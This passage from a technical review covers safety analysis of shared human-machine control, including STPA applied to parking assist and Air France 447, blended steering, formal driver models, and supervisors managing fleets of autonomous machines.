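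The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, in which a pilot expected the autothrottle to "wake up", shows why the third question matters. In Thomas's analysis, the flying pilot called for the flight director, a guidance display, to be switched off and assumed that the other pilot had done so. He concluded that the autothrottle was not in its "hold" mode and would therefore add power by itself. Each belief followed from the one before, but the autothrottle was in hold. An investigator who recorded only that the pilot raised the nose at low speed would have little idea what to redesign.

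### One missed braking action in a parking car

*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) applies the extension to a car that parks itself. The team, from General Motors and MIT, included Thomas and France. In their main example, the car is closing on an obstacle, and the unsafe control action is that the "driver does not brake when auto-parking and computer doesn't react to an obstacle".

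The analysts ask what a driver would have to know in order to brake, namely whether the parking assist is on, whether it is reacting properly, and whether an obstacle is in the car's path. A mistake about any of these could explain a failure to brake. The driver may think the assist is on when it is off, expect it to brake automatically, or see an obstacle without realising that the car will hit it. The driver may also not have looked. Automotive Fleet's *Can Drivers Overly Rely on Driver Assistance Tech?* (2017) reports research suggesting that drivers are susceptible to distraction while using parking assist.

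Green and colleagues distinguish between a driver who believes that a pedestrian is behind the car, one who believes that nobody is there, and one who knows that they don't know. The third driver may stop to check, so a display that makes the driver falsely confident could be worse than one that leaves some doubt.

Next, the analysts ask how the false belief arose. The assist may have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver may have noticed the change and misunderstood it. Finally, they consider a driver who knows that the assist is on, sees the obstacle and knows that the car has not reacted. This driver may still not brake because they don't realise that the pedal works while the assist is on, decide to switch the assist off instead, or are waiting for it to act.

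Green and colleagues' example stops at these causes. The next step could be to write requirements using Thomas's templates, such as "Component A must be able to respond within B seconds to avoid C". The requirements in this table are one set that could be derived this way.

| Cause | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| The assist switches itself off and the driver does not notice | The car must stop and hold its brakes before the assist switches off, until the driver takes over |
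| The driver notices the change but misunderstands it | The display must state whether the driver or the computer is steering and braking |
| The driver does not know that the brake pedal works | The pedal must always override the assist, and the car must explain this before first use |
| The driver switches the assist off instead of braking | Switching the assist off while the car is moving must bring the car to a stop |
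| The driver waits for the assist to brake | The parking speed must be low enough for a driver to stop the car after seeing that it has not braked |

The last requirement is the most demanding. At 5 km/h a car travels 1.4 metres each second, so a driver who waits one second to see whether it will brake may use up all the available space. A computer cannot warn the driver about an obstacle it has failed to detect, but limiting the speed works even then.

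Some of these requirements correct the driver's beliefs, while others make a wrong belief less dangerous. The second kind is usually safer because it doesn't rely on the driver noticing a message. Thomas gives the example of an electronic gear selector that American regulators criticised for its poor tactile and visual feedback, which made drivers more likely to select the wrong gear. A driver could then get out of a car that was not in park. Audi used a similar selector in its A8, but the car's software applied the parking brake if the driver got out.

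### Four levels of automated parking

Green and colleagues repeated the analysis for four designs, each automating more of the task. They split SAE's Level 2 into two versions and counted the unsafe control actions for the driver and for the computer.

| Design | What the car does | Driver's unsafe actions | Computer's unsafe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
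| Level 2a | Also brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Level 2b | Also changes gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| Level 3 | Also detects obstacles and responds to them | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The numbers in the driver's column hardly change between designs, and the highest is for the most automated one. An engineer who saw automation as a way to remove opportunities for human error might expect them to fall towards zero. Handing over the pedals and gears did remove some ways for the driver to go wrong, but each design introduced others.

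All 28 of the computer's unsafe actions at Level 3 had already appeared at Level 2b. For the driver, 32 carried over, six disappeared and 12 were new. Giving the computer responsibility for watching the surroundings therefore added unsafe actions only for the driver, and a designer who reviewed only the software commands would have missed them. Reusing the Level 2b analysis also saves work, since it had already identified 60 of the 72 unsafe actions at Level 3.

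The comparison is best used to find where a new design needs attention. The ratio of the counts, 72 for Level 3 parking to 47 for Level 1, doesn't measure relative danger, because the counts leave out how often each action would occur and how much harm it would do. One common mistake at Level 1 could matter more than all 12 of the new ones at Level 3. The counts also depend on how finely the analysts divide the driver's task.

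### Air France 447

France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied the extension to Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that stalled in 2009 after it lost reliable airspeed readings and its autopilot disconnected. They examined how pilots control pitch, the angle of the nose, when recovering from a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. Recovery requires lowering the nose, but the pilot flying Air France 447 raised it.

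The crew probably believed that the A330's computers would prevent a stall, which makes that action easier to understand. In normal operation, called "normal law", the computers do prevent pilots from stalling the aircraft. Code7700's *Case Study Air France 447*, an account on an aviation website, explains that pilots learned this in training and spent all their flying time under normal law. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft changed to an "alternate law" with fewer restrictions, under which a pilot could stall it, so a belief that had been correct on every earlier flight was now wrong.

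Training also affected how the pilot chose an action. According to Human Factors 101's *Air France Flight 447*, the flying pilot thought the aircraft was losing height and pulled the nose up. Most of the crew's training for such upsets had involved aircraft close to the ground, where pulling up is the natural response, and people fall back on automatic responses under stress. The pilots also had poor feedback from each other, because their sidesticks were not linked and neither could feel what the other was doing. This suggests three places to intervene, none of which is apparent from the label "pilot error": the indication that the control law has changed, the training for stalls at high altitude, and the link between the sticks.

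These accounts rely on hindsight, and nobody can observe what the pilots believed. The accident is also hard to represent in a model with only one person in the loop, because the crew had to share an understanding of what was happening. *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* (Salmon, Walker and Stanton, 2016) analyses the same accident using distributed situation awareness, which treats awareness as spread across people and equipment. An STPA analyst can model each pilot as a separate controller, but must then also represent what each pilot believes about the other.

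### Adding situation awareness

Two later versions of the method put Endsley's three parts of situation awareness inside the human controller. *AV-PsySafe* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2024) places perception, comprehension and projection alongside the driver's beliefs, and adds the driver's psychological state. It aims to prevent psychological harm, such as stress or lost trust, rather than collisions. In its example, malfunctioning brakes make a Level 4 car swerve from side to side while changing lanes. The driver asks to take over, but the car rejects the request and displays a vague message, which the driver has no time to work out.

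Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, went further by replacing the updating of beliefs in the earlier human model with the three parts. They also replaced the "control algorithm" of the general STPA loop with a decision-making process, because they argued that people do not follow fixed algorithms. Their example is a car that makes an emergency stop for a dog walker who has barely stepped into the road, when it could have slowed down and steered around them.

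Situation awareness gives analysts familiar terms, but the parking analysis already contained much of what they describe. A driver who doesn't notice that the assist has switched off has failed to perceive the change, one who notices but misunderstands it has failed to comprehend it, and one who waits for the car to brake has made a wrong projection. The newer versions make it easier to check that an analysis has covered perception, comprehension and projection. They help less with decisions, where a driver who understands the situation perfectly may still choose the wrong action.

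Little evidence supports either version so far. The 2024 paper does not claim full validation, and each paper relies on one invented scenario. The ratings also depend heavily on the analyst's judgement, as the swerving car example shows. Sirgabsou and colleagues rated the situation as simple to control because the driver or the automation had several possible manoeuvres, but in their scenario the car had just blocked the driver from taking over. An analyst who gave that more weight would have chosen a more serious rating.

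### Can analysts foresee enough?

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues that STPA relies too heavily on foresight. Its users have to identify hazardous scenarios during design, but modern systems keep changing in use and their parts interact in unpredicted ways. He also objects that the work grows too quickly as more facts are considered. The three yes-or-no facts in the parking example can combine in eight ways, and twenty such facts can combine in more than a million.

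Harel would instead define a limited number of normal operating scenarios and have the running system check that all its parts are following the same one. If they are not, it would switch to a restricted safe mode. In one of his examples, from Kandahar in 2001, someone changed the battery of a GPS unit that held a target's coordinates. The unit reset and replaced the target's position with its own. The operator and the device were no longer engaged in the same task, even though nothing had broken.

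The reset after a battery change is a good example of a dangerous mismatch, but STPA is unlikely to overlook it, because Green and colleagues tell analysts to look specifically for automatic mode changes that leave a person with an outdated belief. Analysts also do not have to examine every combination of facts separately, because they can work at a higher level of abstraction and reuse earlier results.

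Harel's claim that the analysis is laborious is better supported. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) applies the France and Thomas extension to the safety pilot of a German research aircraft, and its appendix of loss scenarios runs to about twenty pages for six unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas, however, write that STPA has turned out to be much cheaper than traditional methods. Both claims could be true if the older methods are even more laborious.

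Harel's alternative would reduce the dependence on foresight but not remove it, because people would still need to define the right scenarios in advance. He acknowledges that success depends heavily on the quality of those definitions and that the theory still needs to be formalised and empirically validated. For now, checking assumptions during operation looks like a sensible addition to STPA, with little reason to treat it as a replacement.

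### Numbers, judgement and evidence

Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave probabilities out of STPA, such as the probability that a driver will fail to brake. In traditional methods, analysts treat failures as random events, estimate how often each occurs and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that the failures of people and software are not random. A driver who misunderstands a display will probably misunderstand it again in the same circumstances, so the mistake is not random like the failure of a worn part.

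That is a good reason to distrust a single error rate for "the driver", but it leaves designers with a long list of causes and no measure of which ones matter most. A safety case may also need some estimate of how often people fail, though one is hard to obtain. The crossover model can supply numbers for part of the problem, but no comparable equation gives the chance that a driver misreads a display. For example, an analyst using STPA might identify "the remote driver steers too late because the video is old" as a scenario. The crossover model's equation suggests that a driver with w = 3 and T = 0.3 could tolerate less than 0.22 seconds of link delay, so a sensible requirement would be well below that.

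The results also depend on who does the analysis. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) tells newcomers that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Small differences in wording can matter too. The parking analysis begins with a driver who fails to brake "when auto-parking", and one of the causes is that the assist has switched itself off. A literal-minded analyst might exclude that cause because the car is then no longer parking itself. Green and colleagues also use a version of the sentence without "when auto-parking", which avoids the problem.

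The most substantial evidence for STPA comes from a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). Teams of specialists from American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, ICAO and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through standard safety assessments. The organisers then revealed safety problems that had emerged in service, which neither the teams nor the original assessors had known about, and compared them with what each method had found.

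The participants found real flaws, including some in human interactions, that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. They also judged STPA better at identifying assumptions about human factors, and most believed it would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. The concealed events make this a better test than asking users whether they like the method. But Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and Van Houdt was one of the study's sponsors, so neither was neutral. The eleven key findings also don't include detection rates or a count of the flaws that the STPA teams missed. Leveson and Thomas make stronger claims, including that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods did, but these claims also come from the method's developers.

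The evidence for the human extension is weaker. Stoll shows that someone outside the original team can apply it and obtain recommendations for design and training. The parking and Air France 447 analyses show that the extension produces plausible explanations, but these are easy to produce, especially after an accident. To test it properly, one team could list the reasons why a driver might fail to brake while parking. A second team could then observe new users in a safe test area with a soft obstacle, interview those who did not brake, and count how many of their reasons were on the list.

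## How is control shared between a person and a machine modelled?

The parking analysis treated the driver and the computer as two controllers of one car, but the motor industry's traditional risk diagram shows only one controller, a driver who perceives the road and operates the car's control systems. The diagram comes from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a consortium that the British government set up in the early 1990s. Engineers who use it assume that the driver is always in control and aware of the situation. If an electronic system develops a fault, they can often disable it and leave the driver to cope.

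Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, explain that this approach fails once a machine does some of the driving, because the MISRA diagram cannot show two problems that arise. The driver may not be paying attention when the machine needs help, and the machine can misperceive the road even when no part has failed.

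A first attempt at modelling shared control split the driver's box into a human half and a machine half. This mostly made the diagram more complicated, but it showed how differently a person and a machine perceive the same road.

### The enhanced vehicle control model

Their final version instead divides the driving task by level, using psychologist John Michon's 1985 model of driving. A person, a machine or both can handle each level.

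- **Strategy:** choosing the destination and route, which rarely needs an immediate response.
- **Manoeuvring:** negotiating a junction or choosing a speed for the conditions, which takes a few seconds and mostly follows rules.
- **Control:** steering, accelerating and braking, which skilled drivers do automatically within fractions of a second.

Each level sets conditions for the one below. A driver who is running late may choose faster manoeuvres, and one who knows the road is icy will steer and brake more gently. Information also travels upwards, for example when slow traffic changes the expected arrival time.

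The model then adds perception. A person relies on sight and the sense of balance, while a machine may use radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each uses these inputs to form beliefs about the road and the car (the process models of the previous section). A comparator checks these beliefs against new information, and a large difference can change both the beliefs and the decisions at any of the three levels.

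If a driver expects the car to slow down for a queue and it keeps going, the gap between what they expected and what they see grows until they stop thinking about lane position and start wondering whether to use the automated driving feature at all. The size of the gap that triggers this change affects safety, because a driver who reacts to every small surprise will take over unnecessarily, while one who tolerates large surprises may keep using the feature in situations it cannot handle.

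### Three driver-assistance features

Monkhouse and colleagues applied the model to three features, each with more authority over the car than the last. They went through 26 groups of driving tasks and asked who performs each task, who monitors it, and who could notice danger and act in time.

| Feature | What the machine does | A hazard cause that the analysis exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keeps a set speed, or a set distance from the car ahead | Another car cuts in. The system notices it later than an attentive driver would, and may not have the authority to brake hard enough |
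| Cruise control with lane centring | Also steers to keep the car in its lane | Packed snow blocks the radar, and the driver does not realise that the system has lost some of its ability |
| Traffic jam assist | Steers, accelerates and brakes in slow queues | The driver has stopped following events, so responds late or steers too sharply |

The analysis also found tasks missing from the list, because the list was written for manual driving. A driver with lane centring has to decide when the feature is suitable, a strategic task that Monkhouse and colleagues call "Use Automation Appropriately". A driver with traffic jam assist also has to monitor the automation and resume steering.

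These new tasks can be hard even for a careful driver. Audi offered traffic jam assist on both its Q2 and its Q7, but only the Q7 could follow a queue around a stranded vehicle. A driver who had learned to use the feature in a Q7 would have a wrong process model on switching to a Q2, and could not tell from the feature's name that it behaved differently.

In the ratings for traffic jam assist, the machine both performs and monitors most of the affected tasks, but the driver and the machine share responsibility for safety. Monkhouse and colleagues class the feature as Level 3 but say that the driver must remain vigilant, which SAE International's Level 3 does not require. A driver could therefore be partly responsible for the safety of tasks that nobody has asked them to monitor. A manufacturer would need to resolve this conflict before writing the handbook.

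Monkhouse and colleagues said that the model lacked a method for using it and a way to represent time. The diagram can show that a driver takes over, for instance, but not whether this takes two seconds or ten. Their evaluation, which they called preliminary, drew on earlier research about drivers' behaviour. It is better evidence that the model can describe the causes of hazards than that it can help to discover them.

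### Turning the diagram into a hazard analysis

Monkhouse's doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (2022), presents a method adapted from STPA. Its running example is a Level 2 highway assistant like one that Alfa Romeo sells.

1. Analysts identify the losses and hazards. They then list the driving abilities that the feature needs, and record whether the person, the machine or both must perform each one, monitor it and achieve safety.
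2. They redraw the enhanced model as a control structure, including what each party senses and infers.
3. They look for unsafe control actions with STPA's usual prompts, then go through the list of abilities to find more.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could lead to a loss. Monkhouse adds two types of scenario for shared control, along with guiding questions and a diagram of the decision-making cycle.

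For example, falling snow could stop the cameras of a car with lane centring from detecting the lane markings. In the first step, analysts might record that the machine steers, both the machine and the driver monitor the steering, and the driver must ensure safety. In the third step, they could identify "the machine keeps steering after losing the markings" as an unsafe action. In the fourth, they would ask why the driver did not step in. The driver may still see the markings and assume that the cameras can detect them too.

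The responsibilities in the first step concern each party's role, not legal or moral blame. Monkhouse also provides a safety-case argument that uses them. She carried out most of the case studies herself and analysed a highly automated vehicle with engineers from the autonomous-driving company Oxbotica. She describes the result as a proof of concept that needs further evaluation in real product development.

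### The pair as one system

A "joint cognitive system" is a person and a machine analysed as one unit. Monkhouse and colleagues take the idea from Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who define a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour based on experience in order to keep things under control. The analyst then asks whether the pair keeps the car safe, which is a separate question from whether each member does its own job well.

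Hollnagel treats the person and machine as a single system and describes it by the actions available to it, how it chooses between them, and how it understands the situation. An extended version of the model has several control loops running at once and covers how control is lost and regained. Monkhouse and colleagues planned to use this version to add time to their diagram.

The idea is a useful corrective to analysing the driver and the car separately, but it does not specify what should happen when their steering commands conflict. Both commands act on the same front wheels, so the car's designers need a rule for combining them.

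### Blended control

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

u = a · u_person + (1 − a) · u_machine

Here u is the command that the car carries out, and a is the person's share of control, from 0 (the machine has full control) to 1 (the person has full control). This blending differs from haptic shared control, in which the person feels the machine's suggestions as forces on the steering wheel.

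Averaging can turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. Suppose a pallet 1.2 metres wide is lying directly in the path of a car 1.8 metres wide, with free lanes on both sides. To miss it, the centre of the car must pass at least 1.5 metres from the centre of the pallet. The driver decides to pass 2 metres to the left, which counts as −2, and the machine decides to pass 2 metres to the right, or +2. Both plans are sensible, but the blend is

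u = a · (−2) + (1 − a) · 2 = 2 − 4a

With equal shares, u is 0 and the car hits the middle of the pallet. Giving the driver 70% of the control moves the car only 0.8 metres to the left, so it still hits. The car misses the pallet only if a is at most 0.125 or at least 0.875. Real systems usually blend steering angles or forces rather than positions, but left and right commands cancel out in the same way.

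The average fails because the safe choices lie in two separate ranges with the pallet between them. But if every deceleration between 3 and 6 metres per second squared is safe when braking for a queue, any blend of 3.5 and 5 is also safe. Blending therefore suits tasks whose safe commands form one unbroken range, and designers should check this for each manoeuvre.

A gradual handover can cause the same problem. If the machine's share, a, fades steadily from 1 to 0 over two seconds, the blended command steers the car towards the pallet for 1.5 of those seconds. The car should choose which side to pass on before it blends the commands. For instance, the machine could adopt the driver's choice as soon as the driver starts to steer, provided that side is clear.

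In a 2025 review for NASA, *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues describe several projects on electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. The designers of these aircraft expect a single pilot to share much more of the flying with automation than helicopter pilots do today. One project aims to find unsafe combinations of commands that an analyst would probably approve if they examined each command separately.

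The project, led by Nancy Leveson at MIT, extended STPA to teams. Analysts look for gaps, where neither party acts, and overlaps, where both do. The pallet is an overlap. They also look for problems with transfers and mismatches of authority. Because the number of combinations grows quickly, analysts first group commands at a high level, then refine and prioritise the dangerous combinations.

The MIT team also identified nine patterns in how controllers work together, such as sharing authority, transferring it or helping to complete each other's control loops. All nine appeared in the 101 interactions it examined from aerospace systems, and systems not yet in service tended to have more of the patterns. Most of the examples came from research papers on teaming, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that designers are moving towards arrangements that older analyses handle poorly.

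### Models that software can check

*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of human model. A descriptive model, such as Endsley's account of situation awareness, explains behaviour in words. A computational model runs as a program and predicts what a person will do in a chosen scenario. A formal model is a mathematical description that software can use to prove that a property holds in every situation the model includes.

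In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) turn a computational model into a formal one. Their example is a driver following another car on a single-lane road, with automation that can warn the driver or brake.

The method starts with ACT-R, a program that imitates human perception, memory, decisions and movement in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. The simulated driver looks at the time headway h, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed, and changes the acceleration by

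Δa = k₁ · Δh + k₂ · (h − h_follow) · Δt

The first term responds to a change in headway, so the driver eases off when the gap shrinks. The second term moves the car towards the driver's preferred headway, h_follow. The constants k₁ and k₂ set the strength of each response, and Δt is the length of the time step.

ACT-R is too complicated for the proof software to search, so a learning algorithm builds a simpler version. It feeds sequences of headways to the simulated driver and records the responses. If two histories lead to the same responses in every further test, the algorithm merges them into one state. It then tests the model on random sequences and corrects it if the simulated driver responds differently from the model's prediction. With four headway levels, this produced a model with 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each headway level in each state.

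The researchers then combine this driver model with models of the two cars, sensor errors and the automation, and treat the result as a game in which the automation controls only its own actions, not the driver, the other car or the sensor errors. A program called UPPAAL searches for a winning strategy, which is a rule that sets the automation's action in each state so that it never loses, whatever the other players do within the model. If none exists, the designers can improve the driver model or give the automation more powers.

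UPPAAL found a strategy with three modes:

- **Nominal:** the car does what the driver chooses.
- **Advisory:** the automation issues a hint, and the simulated driver checks the headway again.
- **Intervention:** the automation overrides the driver and makes the car brake.

The mode depends on the headway and the predicted time to collision, with example limits of 1.5 and 2 seconds. In one recorded moment, the driver chose an acceleration of +2 and the automation applied −1 instead.

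The proof shows only that the following car does not pass the leader's position before reaching the destination, which on a single lane means not running into the leader. This is weaker than safe driving, because a car travelling one metre behind the leader at high speed would satisfy it. A car that stopped and never arrived would also satisfy it, because the condition given to UPPAAL does not require the car to reach the destination.

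In three rows of the published simulation trace, the mode is nominal and the automation takes no action, so the car should apply exactly the acceleration the driver chose. In two of them the applied acceleration is different, including one where the driver chose −2 and the car received +1. A delay between choosing an acceleration and applying it might explain this, but anyone building on this work should check whether it does.

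### What is a proof worth if the human model is wrong?

In one example, a car travels at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead. The automation can only sound an alert, and the driver model assumes that people brake within 1.5 seconds, at 5 metres per second squared. The car travels 15 metres before the driver reacts and 10 metres while braking, so it stops with 15 metres to spare. Software could prove that this design never hits the obstacle.

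Suppose that a real driver takes 3.5 seconds to react. The car travels 35 metres before braking begins and hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. The proof contained no mistake, but it showed only that the design works if the driver reacts within 3 seconds. Researchers can test that assumption with real people.

If the automation can also brake at 5 metres per second squared when 12 metres remain, the car stops 2 metres short however slowly the driver reacts. An attentive driver will already have stopped, so the automatic braking won't interfere. The proof then depends much less on the driver, though it still depends on the sensors and brakes, and on the driver being unable to cancel the braking by accident. Hajnorouzi and colleagues designed automation that can force the car to brake, so errors in the driver model affect its guarantee less than they would if the system only gave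 advice.

Their driver model is a simplified copy of a simulation, and it always gives the same response to the same history. The framework includes a step that tests the strategy against the full ACT-R driver and corrects the simplified model after a failure, but they had not yet applied this step in the case study. They also ran no trials with people, though they acknowledge that these are needed.

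Other formal models have gaps too. Of the twelve entries in Wang and Pinto's table of formal models, only one can handle probabilities and only three can represent what a person knows or believes. None does both, and none comes with an integrated set of tools. Models of tasks are relatively easy to check, but analysts have to add human errors to them. Models of thinking can show why an error happens, but they soon produce more states than the software can search.

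Models of belief could be especially useful for shared control. One group used a logic of belief to analyse Air France 447 and reproduced the finding that, just before the crash, the pilots did not believe any of the signals on their displays. Another group modelled a pilot who does not know the aircraft's state and is unaware of not knowing it. A model of the pilots' procedures alone would miss both conditions.

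Neogi and colleagues report a similar warning from a team at Iowa State University that a model's results cannot be trusted as evidence of safety if the model leaves out a dangerous scenario. This is a particular problem when modelling the human contribution, because people matter most in situations that designers did not foresee. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of the major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. In more than 45% of those cases, no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction, so a model based on written procedures would probably have omitted the pilots' response.

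Another project in the NASA review, led by Collins Aerospace, modelled a pilot working with an autonomous co-pilot. The researchers proved that the pilot and co-pilot together met their safety requirements if each met their own. They also trained the co-pilot to recognise when the pilot wanted a warning about unreliable position sensors. Its preferences settled after about 35 trials, but the "pilot" was a script that gave prepared responses. A real pilot might answer less consistently, particularly when busy.

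### Failures in the exchange between person and machine

A machine can perform its task well and still communicate badly. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a way to find such problems early in design. They represent the person and the machine each as a loop of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and the two loops may run at very different speeds. Analysts draw both loops, mark each point where information passes between them, and apply a general list of possible failures. They then make each failure specific to the system and trace its causes and effects.

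Part of the list concerns the machine's output. Analysts ask how often the output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether it changes when the input is the same or only slightly different. They also check whether the machine reports its own uncertainty and how it performs in unfamiliar conditions. The rest of the list concerns whether people use the output as the designer intended.

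Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical AI system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. They based the scenario on a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a complex and heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency.

Suppose the controller cannot understand the AI's recommendation quickly enough. Tracing this failure forwards shows that the controller may start ignoring the system (called disuse in this method) or accept recommendations without understanding them (called misuse). Tracing it backwards shows that the cause could be unusual data or a landing order that keeps changing in response to small differences in the input. Designers could make the order more stable by keeping the current one until another is clearly better, but they would need an exception for emergencies, when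 even a small improvement might matter.

The method judges actions against the designer's intentions, which is questionable because it assumes that work as imagined is correct. A controller who ignores an incomprehensible recommendation during a fuel emergency may be taking the safest action available, but the method would still classify this as disuse. Analysts should ask what was sensible for the controller before deciding what to fix. Larwood and colleagues also leave the details of tracing to each project and have not tested the method on a real system.

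Even clear information is useful only if someone has time to check it. Neogi and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which one party has the authority to do a task while another is responsible for the result. The responsible party must monitor the other, which adds work. Researchers at Penn State University simulated this arrangement in a delivery service whose five small electric aircraft made 60 flights in a day. One aircraft had a degraded battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to complete a flight.

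The researchers varied who had which information and when they checked it. No arrangement detected the battery problem perfectly. Monitoring also increased everyone's workload, and when people or machines were busy, they postponed checks until the checks were too late to help. Unlike a late delivery, a skipped check usually goes unnoticed as long as nothing is wrong. A designer who assigns battery monitoring to the operator therefore also needs to decide when the operator will do it, what data they will have, and which other task can wait.

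## How is a person who supervises many machines modelled?

In the Penn State delivery simulation, busy people postponed battery checks until the checks were too late to help. Anyone who supervises many machines has to ration their attention like this continually. Engineers call this work supervisory control. The person sets goals, watches and intervenes, while each machine runs its own inner control loop. Models of steering are little use here, because a designer needs to know how long each machine can manage alone, how much of the person's time it then takes up, and what happens while it waits for attention.

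### Five functions, spread over many people

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's work into five functions:

- **Plan:** decide what the machines should do and within what limits.
- **Teach:** turn the plan into something a machine can follow, such as a program or a route.
- **Monitor:** check that the machines are doing it.
- **Intervene:** step in when they are not, or when the job is finished.
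- **Learn:** use the experience to plan better next time.

One person could do all five for a single robot, but robotaxi companies divide them among engineers, managers and remote staff. In February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants, and their replies show that an assistant may do only a small part of the list. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, limits its specialists to providing information or advice when a lorry requests it. Motional's letter describes a form of learning, in which path plans that its agents have reviewed can become training data. Waymo's letter stresses that its agents do not watch vehicles and wait to intervene.

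If the assistants don't monitor, someone else has to notice when the whole fleet is in trouble. When a company describes each job separately, it is easy to miss that nobody has been assigned to do this, and that gap mattered in San Francisco.

### Stages and levels of automation

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For decisions, the three researchers used a ten-level scale of automation that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank.

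| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 to 4 | Lists the options, narrows them down, or suggests one |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or only when it chooses to |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

This scale is separate from SAE International's six levels, and it can describe arrangements that SAE's levels do not distinguish. May Mobility's letter explains that its agents can approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes and that fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. For those choices the vehicle is near Level 5 on Sheridan's scale, and for ordinary driving it is near the top. (May's software can also turn down a suggestion from the agent, which the scale has no row for.)

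Critics such as Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teamwork between people and robots, object that levels of automation describe how designers have divided the work but hide how the person and the machine depend on each other. Take a driverless car that stops and asks a person whether a school bus has its warning lights on. The car does all the steering and braking, so its level is high. But it needs the person to interpret the scene, which the person can see only through the car's cameras. Changing the level would not show designers whether the picture is good enough. Johnson and Bradshaw want designers to ask what the person and the machine must each be able to observe, predict and direct in the other.

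This objection is weaker against the four stages than against the ten levels. In the school bus example, the four stages make it clear that a person is doing the analysis in a car that otherwise drives itself.

### How many machines can one person serve?

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can serve without their performance dropping. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who worked on teams of robots, derived it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to set it right. While one machine works alone, the person can serve NT/IT others, and counting the first machine as well gives

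fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each warehouse robot runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. One person can serve 10/2 + 1 = 6 robots. Together, the robots need 12 minutes of help in each 12-minute round, which keeps the person constantly busy without making any robot wait.

That only works if the robots need help one at a time. If they get stuck at random, two will often need help at once. The next table keeps the same averages but uses a standard queueing model to let both times vary randomly.

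| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help | Share of time each robot is working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 min | 75% |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 min | 72% |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 min | 67% |

With six robots, the person is idle for almost a fifth of the time, but robots wait longer for help, on average, than the help itself takes. A manager who looked only at the person's idle time might add a seventh robot.

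Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who modelled one operator in charge of several uncrewed aircraft, added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

The wait depends on the number of robots, so a designer has to try several numbers. For six robots, the formula gives 10/(2 + 2.8) + 1, or about 3, so six is too many. For five it gives 3.5, which is still less than five. For four it gives 4.0, so on these figures one person should supervise four robots.

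Cummings and Mitchell counted several kinds of waiting. A machine may queue behind others, wait while the person works out what is going on, or wait because nobody has realised that it needs help. Answering faster does not shorten the last kind of wait.

The extended formula is a rule of thumb. It treats the time a machine waits in the queue as time lost by the person, even though the person is helping another machine. It also treats waits of the same length alike, even though a delay matters more when a car is blocking an ambulance than when a robot is stuck in a quiet aisle.

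### Where the supervisor looks

A supervisor who has to notice problems unprompted must divide their gaze among many displays. In the 1950s and 1960s, John Senders had people watch several dials and found that they looked more often at the ones that changed faster. In theory, to follow a varying signal, a person has to look at it at least twice in each cycle of its fastest variation.

Wickens and his colleagues later added other influences in a model called SEEV, after its four terms:

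attention to a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Analysts give each term a weight. Salience is how much the display stands out, effort is how hard it is to look at, expectancy is how often something new appears there, and value is how much that information matters. A driverless car that has stopped silently at a junction scores poorly on every term except value, because nothing flashes, the supervisor has to open a camera view, and such stops are rare. Designers can compare this score with one that leaves out salience and effort, since a sensible supervisor would look where new information is likely and important. A large difference suggests that the display draws people's attention to the wrong place.

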